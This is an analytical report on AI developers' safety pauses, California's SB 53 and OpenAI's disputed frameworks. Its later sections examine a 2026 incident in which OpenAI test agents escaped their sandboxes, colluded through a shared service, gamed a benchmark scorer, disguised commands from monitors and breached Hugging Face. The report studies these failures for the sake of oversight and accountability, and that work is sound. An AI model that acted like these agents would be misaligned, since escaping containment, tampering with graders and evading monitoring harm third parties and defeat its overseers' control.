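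The September pause was broader. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates it to 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV. If the pause followed the internet access incident, it lasted at most 29 days by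 NDTV's date and at most 11 by the Press Trust's.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI gave no date for resuming the release, so the decision may cost it far more than either pause.

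In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. No rule required Anthropic to pause this work. It had dropped its main rule about pausing six months earlier, and the duties to delay in version 3.4 don't cover a case like this because they depend on what competitors are doing.

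It matters who made these decisions, because a pause that a chief executive chooses is weaker evidence of an internal control than one that someone else imposes on him. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's September pause to the company as a whole. OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell from the pause alone whether the leadership chose it or the board forced it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant development decisions, but that does not establish who first asked for the work to stop.

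### Why a costly act can be better evidence

Almost any company can publish a promise to pause, even if it has no means to keep it. An actual pause delays products and leaves expensive staff and computers underused. If a company without real controls would not accept these losses, then pausing is evidence of real controls. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

An expensive act is evidence that a company has working controls only if the act is less attractive to companies without them. Otherwise, both kinds of company will do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a quiet year 30% of developers with working controls would pause a major training run, compared with 5% of those without. A pause then multiplies the odds that a developer has working controls by six (30%/5%). After a widely reported break-in, perhaps 90% of developers with working controls would pause, but so would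 70% of those without, because customers, legislators and potential plaintiffs are watching. A pause would then multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

By this test, OpenAI's August pause is fairly weak evidence. The intrusion was public, and carrying on as usual could have damaged the company's reputation and its position in any lawsuit. Anthropic had also just disclosed break-ins by its own models. The two companies stopped some work at around the same time, so each probably lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

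The September pause is somewhat better evidence, because a company with no monitoring might never have noticed that a model had reached the internet. Someone at OpenAI noticed, and the company stopped much more than the run in question. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny by then, and a company with poor controls might also accept a pause of less than a month.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits the costly-signal argument best. The company acted on a private test result that it could have ignored or kept quiet, and it gave up a product launch. But the decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Customers don't want an agent that does things they have not authorised, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also hold such a product back. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts good controls in this area, where buyers can judge the result for themselves. A company that withheld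 a model its customers would have liked, because of a danger they would never have seen, would provide much stronger evidence.

Even a sincere pause may show only that the people in charge were worried that week. An internal control should work again when the circumstances recur, even under a different chief executive or with a competitor about to launch, and none of these pauses shows that it would.

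### How the September pause ended

OpenAI had said that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only the company could judge. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and barred internet access during frontier model training. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI described these measures on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

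OpenAI's work during the pause counts in its favour. Having agents attempt an escape is close to an auditor's re-performance of a control. Cutting off internet access is a lasting change to the training system's design that an inspector could check. But OpenAI ran the test, chose the attackers and marked the results itself.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups with some access of their own, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

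### Voluntary rules as a route to law

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* treats voluntary rules as an early stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before American regulators wrote similar practices into law. Companies can try out procedures and learn which are workable, and legislators can then require those of everyone. This has partly happened with AI. Anthropic and GovAI both say that frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws mostly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework, and no legislature had made Anthropic's pause commitment compulsory before the company withdrew it.

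Voluntary rules can also gain legal force without new legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and Wildeford notes that courts often look at what similar companies do. If experts endorse a precaution and it becomes common in the industry, a plaintiff can cite it even if the defendant never adopted it. Filters that block help with biological weapons may be approaching this point, since Anthropic says other companies have introduced similar filters. Unilateral pauses at a capability threshold are much further from becoming an industry norm, and Anthropic's rewrite removed a prominent example that a plaintiff might have cited.

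Wildeford argues that competition can destroy voluntary rules because each company gains market share by cutting corners, whatever its competitors do, even though all of them might be better off if everyone were careful. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Gallagher gives a more direct example from xAI. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.

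The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Competition undid the promise of a pause that might have lasted indefinitely and benefited competitors that had made no such promise. It did not prevent short pauses after incidents, when developers had less to lose by stopping and continuing would have been more embarrassing. If developers regularly stop training after an agent escapes its restrictions, a court may come to treat such pauses as reasonable care, and a company that carried on would have to explain why. A few weeks of stopped work at two companies is too little to establish such a custom. Wildeford also warns that AI may be moving too fast for voluntary practice to become law in the usual way, which took decades in aviation.

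## California's SB 53 and the disputes over OpenAI's safety frameworks

California turned voluntary practice into law by a faster route than the one Wildeford describes. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can therefore sue a developer for breaking its own rules. During 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher works for, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules at several launches. OpenAI denies this, and the dispute is largely about what its documents mean.

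### From a company's promise to a legal duty

SB 53 divides frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model meant to pass the 10^26 threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are classed as large. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for breaking either rule.

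The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

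A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Another topic is the governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest, and any enforceable internal control would appear there. But the law requires only a description, so a company could comply by explaining that its executives weigh the safety team's advice, without giving that team a veto.

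Companies can change their frameworks whenever they like, but they must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A model card, which OpenAI calls a system card, can serve as this report.

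SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody probably doesn't have to be reported unless it leads to a catastrophe. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring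 can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Large developers must also send OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The public cannot see these summaries or the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law.

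A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, these would have been annual and would have started in 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up in business.

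### What the state can check from outside

Anyone could detect some breaches of SB 53 online, but even the state would need company records to find others.

| Duty | What public text can show | What only inside records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Whether it exists and covers the ten topics | Whether staff have procedures to match |
| Follow the framework | Missing results, or results that contradict the framework | Whether the tests, approvals and safeguards happened |
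| Publish changes within 30 days | The new text and the stated reason | When the company really made the change |
| Publish a transparency report | Whether the summaries appeared by the release date | Whether they match the full test results |
| Make no materially false statements | Contradictions between published documents | What the company knew when it made the statement |
| Report critical safety incidents | Very little, because reports are confidential | What happened and when staff discovered it |
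| Send internal-use summaries to OES | Nothing | Whether the summaries reflect the company's assessments |

Anyone can therefore check the written rule, but evidence of whether it is followed stays inside the company unless the company volunteers it, an employee reports a problem or the state investigates. SB 53 helps investigators a little, because a company that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

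Outside watchdogs can use only the information in the middle column, which is why the Midas Project's accusations concern an unclear passage and missing ratings. A careful reader could find both without access to OpenAI's files.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The company's main safety document at the time was the Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and attaches safeguards to each rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High for cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

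The disputed passage in the framework concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project reads the passage as requiring these safeguards once a model has High cybersecurity capability. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it could give this impression for models used internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so on its reading the requirement did not apply.

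Several critics rejected this explanation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

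The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predates the dispute, so it takes no side in it. It summarises the cybersecurity rules as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, followed by the word "probably", and does not mention autonomy as a condition. This suggests that the critics' reading was the natural one, but also that a careful reader had some doubt about it well before OpenAI had a reason to claim ambiguity.

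Whether the framework required misalignment safeguards matters because OpenAI's existing safeguards might not have been enough. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only asynchronously, after the models had acted. OpenAI wrote that, by the standard it would apply to a formal report on internal deployment, this monitoring would not adequately prevent harm or stop a model from undermining other safeguards. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, that statement makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had them.

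OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also thin. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models perform command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

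OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the dangerous capability. It was much less cautious about autonomy, deciding that the model lacked the required level although it had no good way to measure this. A company can reasonably set different standards of proof for different risks, but it should say so in the framework, because otherwise it can choose the standard after seeing the result.

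SB 53's good-faith exception may be of limited help to OpenAI because it covers only false or misleading statements. The law lists breaking a framework as a separate violation, with no such exception. If a court adopted the critics' reading, an honest mistake about the company's own rules could still be a breach, though presumably a less severe one. Under OpenAI's reading, there would be no breach even if the company's monitoring were poor.

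OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Internal records could show whether this explanation was sincere. Minutes from before the launch might show that the Safety Advisory Group had always treated autonomy as a condition, or that staff had planned to add the safeguards and adopted the narrower reading when the safeguards were not ready in time. The published documents are consistent with both accounts.

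### Two frameworks and the missing risk levels

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer document applies the relevant parts of that framework to regulators' requirements.

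The two documents categorize risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by Fortune, OpenAI is supposed to give every new model a level from one to three in each category, and these levels determine which safeguards it must apply. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

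In September, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not published these levels for any major model released since May, listing the GPT-5.6 preview (June), the full GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September). OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, but that rating uses the framework's older scale.

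OpenAI replied that it complies with California law and publishes the results of its work in its system cards and frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework is the basis for managing the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how OpenAI's practices meet regulatory requirements. This reasonably explains why a company might have two documents, but OpenAI didn't say what levels the models received, or whether it assigned any.

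SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and the results. If a framework specifies that an assessment ends in a level from one to three, the level looks like part of the result. The Midas Project's case is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers. It is weaker for harmful manipulation, which the definition does not mention and which OpenAI may have included because of the European code.

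OpenAI could argue that both documents together make up its framework under SB 53, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and does not require them to be in one file. But combining the documents would normally add commitments rather than remove them. The argument would help OpenAI only if a Preparedness Framework rating could substitute for the missing level, and there seems to be no such rating for loss of control.

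Loss of control is also where the level would be most useful. Astra's documentation describes real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to Capital, so OpenAI did not ignore the risk. But without the level, an outsider can't compare that monitoring with what the framework requires. OpenAI may have exceeded the requirement and left out the level, which would take one line to fix, or it may have skipped the assessment, which would mean that a control did not run.

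An investigator would need dated copies of the documents because system cards change after publication. OpenAI (2026) logged changes to the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, adding a note on updated alignment tests and an appendix about a new product. If the company later added the risk levels, the card alone would not show whether it had determined them before the launch.

Models that a company has not released are even harder to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models involved had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company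 releases a model, so the public could not look up the models' rating.

### Reasons to promise less

The Midas Project could make its accusation about missing levels only because OpenAI had promised something specific. It would have had nothing to check if the framework had said only that the company would "consider all relevant risks." SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguely. That reason may well outweigh the higher scores that studies give to detailed frameworks, because a low score does not lead to a lawsuit.

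Anthropic may have responded to this incentive by publishing a separate document for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed it, because it is so easy to follow. A company might also separate its legal duties from its ambitions so that it can keep publishing ambitions it is not sure of meeting, but the effect on enforcement is the same.

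Vague wording can also determine whether a company has to test a model at all. In February, Google released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher suspects this model was behind the update. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it requires each developer to explain how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

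Companies can also weaken a rule just before it would restrict them. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before a launch, and the tests are running late. The company removes the requirement on Monday, launches on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework with a justification four weeks later. The text of SB 53 seems to allow this, since it gives a company 30 days to publish a change and does not say that the old framework applies until then. A prosecutor might argue that leaving the old framework online was misleading, or that the launch-day transparency report should have disclosed the change. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would remove the ambiguity.

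OpenAI called its note about GPT-5.3-Codex a clarification and said that it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. If the note only explained the existing rule, it was not a material change and needed no formal justification. But if the critics read the rule correctly, the note relaxed it just when it applied. SB 53 does not say who decides which reading is right, and without a court case OpenAI effectively decides.

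It isn't obvious how strong these incentives are, because the penalties are small. The law does not explain how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases that the Midas Project listed in September counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing levels counted separately. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum per violation with a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI, and even $12 million is less than 0.002% of that.

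Critics who say the fines are too small to deter anyone therefore need another reason to expect companies to make vaguer promises. A good one is that a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could damage its reputation, help plaintiffs in other cases and expose embarrassing documents. A company's lawyers might well advise it to avoid specific promises for these reasons alone. But if public embarrassment matters this much, the law may also deter breaches better than the fines suggest.

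### Trust but verify

The main case for SB 53's design is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, society remains exposed to serious risks. SB 53 relies on developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify what the developers say. Legislators can later use the accumulated evidence to write stricter laws.

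Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose argument Gallagher summarises, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to write the best standards and that technologists should lead. On this view, it is an advantage that the law does not specify what a framework must contain. Gallagher partly agrees, but wants an independent body to write the standards. Besides the accounting model, she points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for regulatory markets, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such bodies exist for AI yet.

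The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The Midas Project could make its accusations because OpenAI had published frameworks and system cards, and SB 53 made the alleged conduct a possible legal violation. A detailed statute written in 2025 might have missed the problem of autonomous agents altogether. But the accusations from February and September went months without a public ruling from anyone.

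SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify what companies report. OES receives summaries written by the companies and must review the incident reports they send. The law doesn't authorise it to inspect a company, demand raw test results or commission an audit. The attorney general can investigate, but obtaining records may take a long time. In the Hugging Face case, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has ruled on the complaint.

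Singer and colleagues write that, beyond SB 53, California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect some early choices to have lasting effects, including how much detail the state demands in frameworks. Developers might have less incentive to write vaguely if officials treated a framework without usable thresholds as failing to cover the required topic.

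The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to OES, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the report's subject. These moves show how small the pool of experts is from which a state would have to recruit independent checkers, though they do not make the report's argument wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, so stricter rules have support within the industry as well as among its critics.

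### Employees as a source of inside evidence

Without audits, the state's best chance of learning that a control has failed may be to hear it from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report problems to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using contracts to silence them. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

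Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the report. This is the closest SB 53 comes to specifying an internal control. A report triggers the process, and the updates leave a record that an investigator could later inspect.

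Employees who sue over retaliation have a fairly strong position. They need to show only that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues.

The main weakness is that the term "covered employee" includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw colleagues bypass a safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to the California Legislature analysis, late amendments also removed contractors from the protections, so a freelance tester who knows that a safeguard failed may have less protection than the employee who hired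 her. The list of people to whom an employee may safely report also omits OES, the office that receives incident reports.

Vague frameworks weaken these protections too. If a framework itself set the limit of 200 accounts without monitoring, an employee who saw the 201st open before monitoring began could point to a probable violation. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", she has to argue that the monitoring was inappropriate, or that the danger was specific and substantial. She then takes a greater legal risk by speaking up, even though the company's conduct is the same.

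### Enforcement by November 2026

California does not appear to have brought a penalty action under SB 53 as of mid-November 2026. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition and mention none under SB 53.

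The lack of a penalty is weak evidence either that OpenAI complied or that the law doesn't work. The law was less than a year old, investigations are confidential, and a prosecutor might prefer a case with a victim to an argument about the meaning of a framework. A court ruling on either of the OpenAI disputes would be more informative than a fine, because every developer would learn how precisely the wording of its own framework binds it.

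The state has not published a summary of incidents either. OES must produce one every year from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. If the first summary records no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none, failed to notice them, or decided that what happened did not meet the definition.

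Federal law could also displace SB 53 before California has much experience enforcing it. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Gallagher reports that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws. The recommendations did not call for a federal requirement that developers publish safety frameworks or submit them to independent checks.

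## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several of OpenAI's controls at once and left an unusually detailed public record of how they performed. OpenAI published a timeline of its failures, researchers from two outside groups studied transcripts of the agents' work, and California's attorney general sued the company. Readers can now compare some of the promises in OpenAI's frameworks with what happened, whereas before they could check little more than whether the promises were clear and consistent.

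### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a target by exploiting a software flaw. The company ran each AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it can't measure a model's ability to attack if the model refuses to try.

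Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and eventually reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on its production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to a research prototype that it did not intend to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

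In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find the answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better might do little to stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the scorer.

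Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches in their own tests.

### Four controls and how they performed

| Control | How it was meant to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each agent has its own sandbox, and separate controls limit its network access | Agents gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May and again on 8 July, and about 1,200 communicated with one another |
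| Monitoring | Security software watches the research systems, and another system checks agents' reasoning | The software raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but the checks on reasoning had focused on internal coding work |
| Time to detection | OpenAI promised constant oversight, according to the attorney general | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
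| Escalation | On-call staff investigate alerts and advise whether to stop a test | Staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue |

The isolation failed partly because of its design. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the shared internal service, and Wijk and colleagues understand that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could notice one another there before exchanging any messages. An outsider could not have learned this from a description of the sandboxes alone, because the weakness was in the service and credentials they shared.

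The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and no company can promise that its software has none. OpenAI concludes that it needs several independent controls, so that a failure in one does not let an agent out. This is sensible, but OpenAI had reason to reach that conclusion earlier. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get internet access through the shared service. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw both the forbidden internet access and the agents' messages.

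More seriously, OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, which fits OpenAI's own timeline.

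### The alert that stopped nothing

The alert of 27 June is the most useful evidence about OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's security software detected suspicious activity, and the people who investigated correctly traced it to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

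Detection worked on this occasion but had no consequence. An auditor would want to know whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test and whether they had a rule for when to do so, but OpenAI has not published this. It plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and to clarify who can pause or end affected work, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June.

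OpenAI also failed to share information internally. The responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. If they had known, they might have treated the compromise as the work of many cooperating agents and been slower to resume testing.

The attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI gives a different sequence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files containing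 Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably connected to the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's shutdown was more decisive than its earlier responses, but initially incomplete. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On 29 July, the company found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI apparently didn't have a complete list of where the models were running, which a company needs if it wants to stop using a model.

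### Whether the new controls would have helped

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research tests. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. An outsider could test it by running the monitor on the stored transcripts. But an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the staff had two weeks' warning and let the test continue.

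The new escalation rule may therefore be more valuable than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the test continued unless someone found a good enough reason to stop it.

According to OpenAI's timeline for 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents that had broken into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. If the one-hour limit had applied and staff had followed it, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. A quick response matters because agents like these can work fast. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent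 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours.

The monitor might also be less reliable with a new model than with the July transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but an outsider can't tell. OpenAI also reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

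OpenAI points out that the safeguards in its products would have made the attack much less likely. In its experiments, running the model with the product's instructions and software cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but it is a weak defence of OpenAI's research controls, because the company's most capable models run first in research, often with the fewest safeguards, and OpenAI must rely more on containment there.

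### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. When they told OpenAI that the data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them more data.

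OpenAI also limited what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. It chose the dates and excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training, their later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

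Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, and it independently confirms that the isolation failed, but it offers almost no evidence about monitoring or escalation. Apart from Hugging Face's disclosure, most of what the public knows about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself, and an auditor would class that kind of evidence as inquiry.

The investigators say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American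 plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active, what in a model's training caused the misconduct, and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects this to take weeks or months. The August investigation only partly established which safeguards were active, and it did not establish the cause in training or assess the fixes.

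### From inquiry to lawsuit

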